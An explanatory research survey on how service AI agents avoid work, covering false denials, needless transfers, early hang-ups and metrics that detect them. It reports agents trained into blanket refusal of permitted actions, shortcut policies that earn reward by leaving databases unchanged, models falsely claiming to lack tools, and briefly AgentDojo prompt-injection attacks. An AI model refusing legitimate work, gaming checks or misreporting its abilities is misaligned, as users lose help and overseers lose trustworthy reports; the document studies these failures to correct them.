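- Transfer precision: the share of the agent's transfers that were needed.
- Transfer recall: the share of the cases needing a transfer in which the agent makes one.
- Early-ending rate: the share of all dialogues that the agent ends early.
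- Write calls per dialogue: the total number of write calls divided by the number of dialogues.

The table gives these rates for the weak agent and for three scripted baselines, which are short programs that deny, transfer or hang up regardless of the request. The figures are based on the assumption that the weak agent makes one write call in each dialogue where it changes anything.

| | Deny-all | Transfer-all | Hang-up | Weak agent |
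|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state score out of 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Completion rate on eligible requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| False-denial rate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Transfer precision | undefined | 10% | undefined | 33% |
| Transfer recall | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Early-ending rate | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Write calls per dialogue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |

None of these rates is enough on its own. The transfer-all program has a perfect false-denial rate and perfect transfer recall, and the deny-all program never ends a dialogue early. Only the completion rate and the number of write calls distinguish the weak agent from all three programs. An agent that grants every request would do well on both, so a developer also needs to measure the share of ineligible requests that the agent grants, which is 50% for the weak agent.

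In total, the weak agent makes 35 wrong write calls in 100 dialogues. If these are harmful enough, an operator may reasonably prefer the deny-all program. The scores of 40 and 38 don't help an operator decide, because they would be the same even if every wrong write call were harmless.

Developers who need a single number can check what the agent did on each task, then average the success rates for the three kinds of task. The weak agent then scores (30% + 50% + 50%)/3, or about 43%. Deny-all and transfer-all each succeed on every task of one kind and fail the rest, so they score 33%. The hang-up program scores 0. Adding ineligible requests to the test raises the deny-all program's end-state score but not this average.

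Most of these rates need two sets of labels. Someone has to mark each task as eligible, ineligible or in need of a transfer, and a person or a model has to classify what the agent did, because a refusal and a goodbye look the same in the database. Write calls can be counted from the log without labels. In the runs that Cuadron and colleagues analysed, they made up about 14% to 18% of all steps. If the number falls towards zero during training while most requests are eligible, the agent has stopped doing the tasks, regardless of its reward. Tracking write calls during training would show a collapse like the one Li and Shi saw in their airline agent.

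The size of the test also limits its precision. With only 10 transfer cases, a measured recall of 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the true recall could easily be 35% or 65%. The false-denial rate, based on 60 requests, has a standard error of about 5 points. A developer who wants to measure transfer recall more precisely needs more tasks that call for a transfer.

Scripted baselines are easy to run but rare. Zhu and colleagues include reporting results for trivial agents in their checklist for benchmark developers. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this item, with results from a plain search engine. Running the three programs on a set of service tasks before training would show how much reward an agent could earn from each shortcut. These runs are worth repeating after each change to the reward. For instance, if a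 developer penalizes transfers in the 100-task test, the transfer-all program falls behind, but deny-all still scores 40.

### Work avoidance in contact centres

Contact centre managers look for the same behaviour in human staff. They call it work avoidance, which means refusing, transferring or dropping a contact to escape work that the employee could have done. A reviewer can check for it with one yes-or-no question. According to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), trained evaluators usually do such reviews by answering the questions of a standard rubric, such as whether the agent greeted the customer, and they typically review less than 5% of all contacts.

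Asking a reviewer whether the agent avoided work covers all three shortcuts at once, and the reviewer can consider the agent's stated reason, which an end-state check ignores. But a reviewer who has only the transcript may, like the customer, mistake a confident false denial for a correct one. The reviewer also has to judge the agent's motive, which is hard to establish even for a human employee, whereas measuring the false-denial rate requires only the facts of the case and the agent's decision.

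Small samples can also miss rare shortcuts. If an agent takes a shortcut in 2% of its dialogues, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance of containing no example. An end-state check or a count of write calls can cover every simulated dialogue.

Companies increasingly use language models for these reviews, which solves the volume problem but makes the answers less stable. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues gave 18 models 3,000 real transcripts and changed details that should not affect the result, such as the agent's name or how polite the agent sounded. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the yes-or-no answers flipped. Information about the agent's past performance had the largest effect, flipping answers in up to 16.4% of cases. The weak agent's early-ending rate is only 5%, so a model reviewer's answers would need checking against human labels before anyone used them to measure a rate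 that small.

### From simulated customers to people

All the rates above depend on how the customer behaves, and in most tests a language model plays the customer. Two studies from 2026 had people play the customer in τ-bench tasks instead.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three dialogues per task. They then ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, with 31 different user simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the dialogues with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to those four models' trouble following complex instructions.

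The simulated customers were easier to serve than real people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one conversation about returning an air purifier, the person gave information only when asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o finished in three. GPT-4o also proposed an alternative or changed course in 19.1% of its turns, more than twice as often as people did.

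This last difference could affect false denials. A customer who readily accepts an alternative may let a wrong refusal stand, while an annoyed one may demand a supervisor, give up, or object and make the agent check again. Simulators could therefore make the rates of false denials, transfers and early endings too high or too low, and the study's overall success rates do not show which.

Zhou and colleagues also asked each participant whether the agent had completed the task. Participants could answer "no" because of a policy issue that the agent had clearly explained, which separates a reasoned refusal from a plain failure, unlike the benchmark's reward. Of the dialogues with this answer, 81% had earned a reward of 1. The other 19% may include false denials, since the agent blamed the policy but the grader expected a different outcome. However, the study used the original tasks, and faulty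 answer keys would produce the same pattern. The 81% may also include false denials, because an unchanged database earns the reward whatever explanation the agent gives, and a participant can be persuaded by a policy that the agent made up.

Participants judged 33% of the dialogues the grader rewarded to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the unrewarded ones to be successes. Customers' opinions therefore can't replace an end-state check, which can detect a wrong booking that the customer missed, but they do reflect a bad experience that the check doesn't measure.

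Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at how the gap varies with the task and the customer. They ran GPT-4o as both agent and simulated user five times on each retail task, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. People from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in these 18 tasks. To compare the results, the study used a calibration error,

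Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with the simulator at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human dialogues at that level.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average on these tasks is 50% by construction. The overall gap looks small because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator three times out of five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

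Some of this may come from how Seshadri and colleagues selected the tasks. A task that the agent solves one time in five will still fail in all five runs about a third of the time, so the agent should do somewhat better on a new attempt at tasks chosen because all five runs failed, even with the same simulator. This selection effect is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups of people, who all drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the gap was nearly 19 points among those aged 55 and over. Differences between the countries were not statistically significant.

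Measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks, success ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A false-denial rate measured with one simulator is therefore best used to compare agents under identical conditions. It does not predict how often an agent will turn away real customers, and an average can hide a group that the agent serves badly.

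Under an end-state check, a scripted baseline that never makes a write call gets the same score whoever is talking to it, because it always leaves the database unchanged. A working agent's score can change with the user. An agent that beats the deny-all program by ten points with a cooperative simulator could fall behind it with people if its success rate dropped by 14 points. GPT-5.2's success rate dropped by that much between the easiest simulator and the human participants.

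Zhou and colleagues tried to make the simulator more realistic by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the simulator became less polite and held back more information, as people do, but the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. To estimate how often agents use each of the three shortcuts, that smaller set would need enough eligible requests, ineligible requests and transfer cases.

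Even with a perfect simulator, the mix of requests would still differ between a test and a live service. Suppose that out of 1,000 real contacts, 800 are eligible, 180 are ineligible and 20 need a transfer, and the weak agent behaves exactly as it did in the test. It makes 10 necessary transfers and about 133 needless ones, so its transfer precision falls from 33% to 7%. Its transfer recall and false-denial rate stay the same, because each is a share of a single kind of request. To know how many needless transfers will reach the staff, an operator has to recalculate precision with the live mix.

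## Blanket denial: when agents learn to avoid an action instead of its conditions

An operator who wants an agent to issue refunds only under certain conditions may end up with one that never issues them. This can happen even if the training data contain no wrongful refusals, as long as refunds appear mostly in punished examples. If 95 of 100 training examples with a refund break the policy, an agent that never issues refunds would be right in 95 of those cases without checking any customer's record. If all 100 break the policy, the rule "never issue a refund" fits the data as well as the operator's own rule.

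A toy model shows how permitted refunds get lost. Suppose the log-odds that the agent issues a refund are

b + wf,

where f is 1 if the policy forbids the refund and 0 if it allows it. The number b is the agent's general tendency to issue refunds, and w is the effect of the condition. With b = w = 0, the agent issues a refund half the time in either case. Punished refunds affect only the sum b + w, so training on them alone pushes both numbers down equally. Once each has reached −2, the chance of a forbidden refund is 1.8%, but the chance of a permitted one has also fallen, from 50% to 12%. The operator wanted b = 0 and w = −4, which gives the same 1.8% for forbidden refunds and leaves permitted ones at 50%. Only examples of permitted refunds distinguish the two solutions.

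A real language model has billions of parameters and can already read a written condition, so it may do better than this. The most detailed evidence comes from Yu, who recorded which tools an agent still used after training.

### Training on the verdicts of a policy checker

Yu trained Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks. An attacker plants instructions in the text the agents read, such as an order to send money to the attacker's account. The pressure to break the rules comes from this attacker rather than from a customer with an ineligible request, but the agent still has to learn which payments to make and which to withhold.

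The policy checker is a program that permits or denies each tool call. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of the three settings and converted it into rules with the *NOMOS* compiler (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026). The compiler runs a language model five times to propose rules from a fixed list of conditions. It keeps the rules proposed in a majority of runs, and a program repairs or discards any that cannot work. One banking rule forbids a payment if the user never named the recipient and the account history doesn't contain them. The checker takes its facts from the user's messages and the tools' replies, never from the agent's statements, so the agent can't get a payment permitted by claiming the user approved it.

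The agent attempted each training task four times under each attack, and also attempted the tasks without an attack, producing 2,351 scored rollouts. Yu fine-tuned the model on 158 of the rollouts that completed the task without a forbidden call, then built 113 DPO pairs from the full set of rollouts, cutting each rejected dialogue just after its first forbidden call.

For each pair, DPO minimises

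−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)),

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log-probability of the chosen and rejected dialogues since DPO began, σ is the logistic function and β was 0.1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two. If the rejected dialogues use a tool more often than the chosen ones, the model can widen the gap by making every use of that tool less likely. Yu added a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen dialogue, but this protects a tool only if the chosen dialogues use it.

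The controls used the same chosen dialogues but changed how Yu picked the rejected ones. The table gives results under attack on tasks left out of training, with the checker switched off. The first two rows involve no preference training.

| Rejected dialogues | Share containing a violation | Test runs with a violation | Tasks completed | Tasks needing a write call completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
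| None (original model) | – | 37.2% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| None (fine-tuned on positives) | – | 28.8% | 40.2% | 21.3% |
| Failures without a violation | 0% | 31.9% | 41.0% | 20.6% |
| Any failures | 55% | 20.2% | 45.1% | 20.6% |
| Successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% | 40.2% | 19.0% |
| Violations found by the checker | 100% | 10.3% | 39.9% | 21.1% |

Preference training reduced violations most when every rejected dialogue contained one, and did not reduce them at all when the rejected dialogues were failures without violations. The improvement therefore came from the checker's verdicts. Successful attacks also fell, from 12.4% to 0.5% of runs. The evidence is weaker that cutting the dialogue at the forbidden call matters. The model trained with random cuts committed a violation in 16.9% of runs, compared with 9.2% for the matching model trained with cuts at the forbidden call, but Yu trained the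 random-cut model only once and the confidence interval for the difference reaches zero.

### Which calls the agent stopped making

The last column of the table averages over three settings, so compliance can appear harmless there even when task success falls sharply in one of them. In one training run, success on tasks that need a write call fell from 64.3% to 0% in the travel setting, while it rose from 12.9% to 23.7% in the office setting and stayed at 25.0% in banking.

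The travel figure comes from two tasks, each tested with seven attacks, so 64.3% is 9 of 14 runs. Both tasks require a calendar entry, and the trained agent had stopped using the tool that creates them, which alone brought its success rate to zero.

In banking, forbidden calls to send_money, the payment tool, fell from 91.1 to 0 per 100 runs. Permitted calls also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, or from 11 to 1 in the 45 banking runs. The drop in permitted calls overstates the loss of legitimate work, because the rules allow any payment to someone in the account history, even one that an attacker ordered. The agent had largely given up some of the tools whose use it had seen punished, but it used unrestricted tools almost as often as before. For instance, calls that created a file went from 8.4 to 8.0 per 100 runs.

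For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Yu started with a model already trained on filtered successful dialogues. It passed 40.0% of 60 test dialogues (20 tasks, three attempts each) and averaged 0.78 write calls per dialogue. After preference training on 91 pairs, it made no write calls in any of the 60 dialogues but still passed 31.7%, because the correct outcome of some tasks is an unchanged database.

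Before this training, the base model had a pass rate of only 21.7%. It made 3.2 write calls per dialogue, and 88.5% of them broke a rule. A developer who looked only at the pass rate and the violations would see the inactive agent as a clear improvement. A control agent trained on failures picked without the checker still made 0.4 write calls per dialogue, but its pass rate was 30.0%, slightly below the inactive agent's.

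The checker added little in this setting because a forbidden write call usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so 95% to 99% of the successful dialogues were already free of violations. The useful information came from the failures, and the rejected dialogues consisted largely of the kinds of write calls that the tasks require. The training loss fell to 0.44 by the fourth step, compared with 0.65 for the control. Yu takes such fast separation as a sign that the rejected dialogues shared some feature, which could be the presence of a write call.

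### The 41 matched contexts

An agent that makes fewer permitted calls on new tasks may be avoiding the tool, or it may rarely get as far as using it. To test this more directly, Yu cut training dialogues at 41 points where the agent's next call could go to a permitted target, such as an account the user had named, or a forbidden one, such as an account the attacker had supplied. Each model continued once from each point.

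| Model | Permitted call | Forbidden call | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 23 | 10 |
| Trained on failures without a violation | 9 | 18 | 14 |
| Trained on violations found by the checker | 10 | 0 | 31 |

The agent made ten permitted calls and no forbidden ones, so it had learned to tell some targets apart rather than avoid every call. All ten were payments or emails. It made no hotel bookings or calendar entries, even where the rules allowed them.

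Most of the improvement still came from making fewer forbidden calls, which fell by 23, while permitted calls rose by only two. The trained model had also seen 13 of the 41 openings in its rejected dialogues, which makes the test easier. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model had seen none of them in its own rejected dialogues and gave a similar result, with permitted calls rising from 6 to 10 and forbidden calls falling from 8 to 0.

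Payments did occur in these contexts, whereas the larger model made almost none in the held-out banking tasks. An agent may distinguish good payments from bad ones in situations close to its training data but avoid payments elsewhere. A developer who tests only familiar situations could miss this kind of blanket denial.

### The coverage condition

Yu explains the lost calls with a coverage condition, which requires that a guarded action (one restricted by some rule) appear in both permitted and forbidden contexts. Otherwise, an agent learning from whole dialogues cannot tell whether the action itself was bad or only the circumstances. In a pool of 3,345 training rollouts, those without violations contained no legitimate use of send_money. For sending emails in the travel setting, there were 3 legitimate uses and 120 denials.

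Coverage isn't sufficient, however, since the agent stopped making calendar entries in travel even though the pool contained 25 legitimate ones. A plausible reason, which Yu did not test, is that DPO compares two dialogues about the same task. Suppose the user only wants information about hotels, and an attacker's text orders a calendar entry. The rejected dialogue contains the entry and the chosen one doesn't, so the pair favours avoiding the calendar, no matter how many legitimate entries occur in other tasks. In a more informative pair, both dialogues would contain a calendar entry, but the user would have requested only one of them.

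Yu also tried to limit the imbalance by capping the number of rejected dialogues for each tool at twice the number of its legitimate uses. Overall success rose from 40.0% to 43.9%. No attacks succeeded, but violations occurred in 11.0% of runs, compared with 9.2% without the cap. The gain came from the office tasks, where success reached 51.8%. Success on travel tasks stayed at 16.7%, and the agent again completed none of the travel tasks that need a write call.

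The rise in office success is hard to attribute to balance because the number of pairs also changed. The capped set was drawn from a larger pool of rollouts but contained only 3 office pairs, down from 26, so office success may have risen because of less preference training on office tasks. Travel pairs increased from 57 to 68. Capping a tool's negative examples this way did not ensure that the remaining pairs showed when to use the tool.

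Punishment can also spread to actions that resemble the punished one. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to suppress 18 kinds of bad action in an office assistant. One kind was making several separate calls where a single batch call would do. In an online shop it had never seen in training, the model succeeded at adding several items to a cart 30% of the time, compared with 96% for a control that received the same amount of further training on good examples only. None of their methods for learning from bad examples fixed the mistakes those methods targeted, such as guessing which of two contacts with the same name the user meant.

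### When the checker refuses legitimate calls

Coverage depends on the checker as well as on the tasks. Of 570 successful training rollouts in Yu's study, 71 contained a call that the checker denied. In 26 of these, the denied call was the one the user had asked for. Training treated these rollouts as violations and left them out of the positive examples.

This is how the payment tool lost its legitimate uses. The only successful payments in the pool came from a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill and the recipient's account number was printed in a file. The checker denied the payment because the user had not typed the number and it was not in the account history. The compiled rule matched the written policy, but the policy was too strict for this request.

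In travel, the rule itself was wrong. It allowed a calendar entry only if the user's messages contained one of twelve words or phrases that signal a request, such as "change", "schedule" or "send". One test task asked the agent to "add an event", and "add" was not on the list. Yu ran the original model, before any training on the checker's verdicts, with the checker blocking forbidden calls. Success on travel tasks that need a write call fell from 64.3% to 21.4%. An agent trained on such verdicts can also learn to refuse valid requests.

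Yu and colleagues found more severe errors in the rules that a language model extracted. A retail policy told the agent to authenticate the customer first. The first version of the rule blocked all tools until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it. If that rule were used as a training signal, every tool call in a new conversation would count as a violation. The compiler detects this kind of deadlock by comparing the rule with the list of tools, then exempts the lookup tools. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline policy and 13% for the retail policy because of structural faults.

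Some faults only show up in real dialogues. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. To find such errors, Yu and colleagues run the rules over recorded dialogues from an agent without a checker and count how many calls in successful dialogues each rule would have blocked. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition would have blocked none of the 44 calls to a tool that restores suspended phone lines, so only the payment request rule needed repair.

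Their program flags a rule if it blocks at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful dialogues, so many wrong refusals go undetected. Yu recommends a stricter test, confirming before training that the checker never denies a write call the user asked for. This needs no extra model calls because the rollouts already exist. Yu found the faults in the payment and calendar rules this way but trained with the rules unchanged.

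Rules about consent need care. In the airline experiments, each write call used up one confirmation, so if a customer approved two changes in a single reply, the second call counted as a violation. When Yu and colleagues measured a different model on the airline tasks, 66.3% of its write calls broke the rules under this reading, but only 36.8% did if one reply could cover several changes. Training on the rejected airline dialogues may therefore have penalized some calls that the customer had approved.

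### Refusals that agents copy

An agent can also learn blanket denial by imitation. Kovalenko and Redchych first fine-tuned their model on a mixture of their own office tasks and 15,001 public examples of tool use. About 780 of the public examples contained stock refusals, such as a claim that the assistant had no suitable tool. The trained model completed 99.4% of new office tasks. But on 400 simple requests from an outside benchmark, each supplied with one suitable tool, it answered 374 without calling the tool. The original model had called the tool every time. Of the 374 answers, 255 contained a false statement that the model lacked the tool.

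Removing the stock refusals and limiting other examples without tool calls fixed this problem, and the model again called a tool for all 400 requests. But this filtering also removed useful examples of declining, and the model became worse at refusing when it should. On 240 requests for which none of the available tools was suitable, the original model correctly declined 213 and the retrained one only 180.

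Adding refusals back in the wrong form did not help. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of their office tasks with tasks that lacked a necessary tool, so the model had to decline them. It still declined 180 of the 240 unsuitable requests. Falcon3-3B, a smaller model from another family, almost stopped using unfamiliar tools when trained on the same data. Its calls per shopping task fell from 6.20 to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

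Training on refusals of harmful requests can have the same effect. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, a set of 18,749 examples that combines refusals of harmful requests with ordinary tool use. The model's accuracy on a test of long tool-use tasks fell from 64.0% to 17.0%, because it largely stopped calling tools. AgentAlign's developers had reported little loss, but they measured usefulness on the harmless tasks of a safety benchmark, which are easier. Including permitted tasks in the training set therefore does not guarantee that the agent will keep doing them.

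The outcome also varies between models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data, would change its use of tools. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, while three other combinations of model and training method kept 94.9% to 99.0% of their calls for such requests. Each result comes from a single training run.

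#### Refusals earlier in the conversation

Refusals can spread within a conversation without any training. Sun and colleagues filled the start of a conversation with harmful requests and short refusals, then gave the agent an ordinary task. Llama-3.1-8B refused 0% of the ordinary tasks with no earlier refusals, 9.2% after five and 14.8% after twenty. The rate rose from 0.6% to 12.8% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 15.7% to 20.8% for Gemma4-4B, but only from 0% to 0.8% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

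The refusals in this experiment followed requests such as transferring money to a suspicious account, not ordinary ineligible requests, so the rates may differ in customer service. Still, when a customer asks for several things, an agent that correctly refuses two refunds may become more likely to refuse an eligible address change. A test with one request per dialogue cannot detect this.

Agents also copy earlier replies that agree to help but take no action. When Sun and colleagues filled the history with ordinary tasks and replies such as "Sure, I can help", but no tool calls, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a second tool-use test fell from 78.9% to 50.4%. When the agent had actually carried out twenty earlier tasks, its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 87.3%.

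Chatbots had a similar problem before they had tools. In early harmlessness training at Anthropic, people who compared pairs of answers to harmful requests often preferred an evasive answer over one that engaged with the request. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper describes training a different assistant to explain its objections. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, and a model's judgements then replaced human ones in the harmlessness part of reinforcement learning. Later tests such as XSTest checked whether models wrongly refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. An explanation makes a refusal more useful, but a service agent can also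 explain a refusal that is wrong.

### Pairing eligible and ineligible tasks

The most direct way to teach an agent a condition is to give it pairs of tasks that differ only in that condition. In Mia Li's case, the booking would have been made 21 hours ago in one task and 30 hours ago in the other. If the grader checks the agent's actions as well as the final database, an agent that always refuses or always cancels will pass one task and fail the other. Only an agent that uses the booking time can earn full reward on both.

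Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built a test on this principle with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair differs in one detail of the request, the database or the tools, which decides whether the agent should act. The agent gets credit only if it is right on both sides. If it ignores the details and acts with probability a, its chance of getting a pair right is

a(1 − a),

which is 0 for an agent that always acts or always refuses and never exceeds 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models stayed below 50%.

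*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates what looks risky from what the policy forbids. It uses several versions of each workflow, including a permitted task that looks risky and a forbidden one that looks routine. GPT-5.5 handled 99.5% of the forbidden tasks safely but completed only 28.7% of the permitted ones. Some of these failures could be ordinary mistakes, but a comparison between two versions of Qwen3.8-27B suggests that caution plays a large part. The standard version completed 37.1% of the permitted tasks and was safe on 97.4% of the forbidden ones, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2% and was safe on 66.4%.

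Developers can also use pairs for training. In *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 7,137 pairs of tasks for itself. The two tasks in each pair differed in one key fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation. After the model was fine-tuned on its own best answers, its score for carrying out harmful tasks on an agent benchmark fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while its score on matching harmless tasks barely changed (76.6 before, 76.7 after). This shows that a model can become more selective without doing less permitted work. The experiment does not isolate the effect of pairing, because the methods it outperformed used neither the pairs nor the task-specific grading criteria.

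A single task can also combine an ineligible request with an eligible one. In an example from *AgenticQwen* (2026), a student asks for a nomination and a profile update. The student's grades and a disciplinary hold rule out the nomination but not the update. The agent must check the records, refuse the nomination and then make the update. It fails the task if it refuses both requests or submits the nomination. Such tasks would also give an agent practice at helping after a refusal.

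Agents still need refusals in their training data. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes computer-use agents trained on ordinary tasks, refusals, and tasks with a risk that the agent can work around. Removing the 81 refusals from the training set cut the share of attacks the agent avoided from 66.3% to 13.0%. But the examples of working around a risk helped the agent keep completing tasks, and extra refusals could not replace them. For a service agent, a comparable example might be a customer who cannot change a basic economy ticket but can cancel it and book another.

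Pairs need to cover every decision the agent makes. Kovalenko and Redchych eventually restored their model's ability to decline with 1,500 examples in which the available tools were related to the request but could not fulfil it. The model then declined 215 of the 240 unsuitable requests, about as many as the original model. On the shopping tasks, however, it made 64 purchases, cancellations or refunds without asking for confirmation, up from 24 before the change. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the contrast between acting and declining had weakened the intermediate step of asking the customer. For service agents, a third version could accompany each pair of eligible and ineligible requests, in which the request is eligible but the customer has not yet agreed to the write call.

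Pairing also cannot make an agent act again once it has stopped, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical refusals. The agent must still attempt some eligible requests, or learn from example dialogues in which another agent or a person fulfils them.

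## Reflexive escalation: when agents hand over cases they could handle

Pairs of eligible and ineligible tasks can teach an agent when to act and when to refuse, but an unsure agent can avoid the choice by transferring the customer to a human. Sometimes the operator wants this, because the policy requires it or because a mistake would cost more than an employee's time. Other transfers are reflexive escalation, in which the agent hands over a case it could have handled.

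### Why a penalised agent prefers to transfer

An end-state check rewards a transfer and a refusal equally, but a violation penalty makes the transfer slightly safer because it usually ends the dialogue. A refused customer may keep arguing and talk the agent into a forbidden write call. If each further turn brings 0.02 violations on average and the penalty weight λ is 1, a refusal followed by five turns of argument has an expected penalty of 0.1, while an immediate transfer has none.

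A transfer also looks responsible. The agent makes no policy claim that could be false, and a reviewer who reads only the messages sees a cautious agent and a customer who will get help. But an employee then has to read the conversation, find the booking and do the work, and the formula r = u − λv has no term for that employee's time.

### When acting is worth the risk

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule that includes this cost. In their model, a correct action costs nothing, a transfer costs c_t, and an error costs c_e, which is larger. If the agent is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p)c_e on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than a transfer when

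p > 1 − c_t/c_e.

Suppose a transfer takes an employee 10 minutes and undoing a wrong cancellation takes 40. Because a transfer takes a quarter as long, the threshold for acting is 75% certainty. An agent that is 85% sure should act, because undoing mistakes would take an average of 6 minutes per case, compared with 10 for a transfer. At 60%, the average would be 16 minutes, so the agent should transfer. If transfers took no time, the threshold would be 100%, and any doubt would justify one.

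Chow's rule is a special case. If a completed task earns 1, an error −λ and a transfer 0, then a transfer earns 1 less than success and an error earns 1 + λ less. The threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ). A needless transfer therefore lowers the agent's reward in training whenever the agent could have earned more by finishing the task. Under an end-state check, it carries no penalty on tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database.

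The rule assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate. An estimate that is always too high by μ lowers the effective threshold by μ, and one that is too low raises it. If the correct threshold is 75%, an agent that underestimates itself by 15 percentage points would transfer every case in which it is right less than 90% of the time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the decision as a stopping problem, in which the agent can reconsider at each step of its work. The paper proves a bound that links the excess cost to errors in the agent's estimate, and it concludes that improving the estimate matters more than improving the decision rule.

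Treating the decision as a stopping problem suits service work because an agent can often improve its estimate with little effort. Before looking up Mia Li's reservation, an agent might be 60% sure that she can cancel. One read call gives it the booking time and makes it nearly certain either way. Transferring her before making that call is hard to justify under any realistic penalty for transferring.

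### What models do when they may hand over

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The tasks came from records of human decisions. A model had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. They used a fifth set, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, as a side check.

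In each test, the model made a prediction in the first turn and decided in the second whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most runs it also received a signal that indicated how accurate a prediction based on a given fact would be, such as the statement that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The experimenters varied the signal to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

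The last column of the table shows how many times worse than a transfer an error would have to be for each threshold to be optimal, according to the threshold rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in transfers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
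| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

A threshold over 100% means that the line fitted to a model's choices stayed above one half even at perfect accuracy. The prompts in these runs gave no costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could get far more transfers without changing the policy. The larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, but GPT-5-nano escalated more readily than the larger GPT-5-mini, so size did not predict which model would escalate more.

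The models also misjudged their own accuracy. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, though Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. The models never stated these estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred them from how often a model escalated without the signal, so a model that becomes more cautious when information is missing would also appear underconfident.

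Low confidence does not explain the high thresholds. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, and still escalated most of the time. Making such a model more confident would not necessarily make it escalate less.

#### Stating the costs

Telling a model how heavily errors are penalized helped mainly when the model could reason about the number. The table shows how often two models made the choice the rule prescribes when the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for a transfer.

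| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

With reasoning alone, Qwen3.5-9B predicted better but escalated less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with stated costs even at its lowest reasoning setting, which still allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition, while the others used 250.

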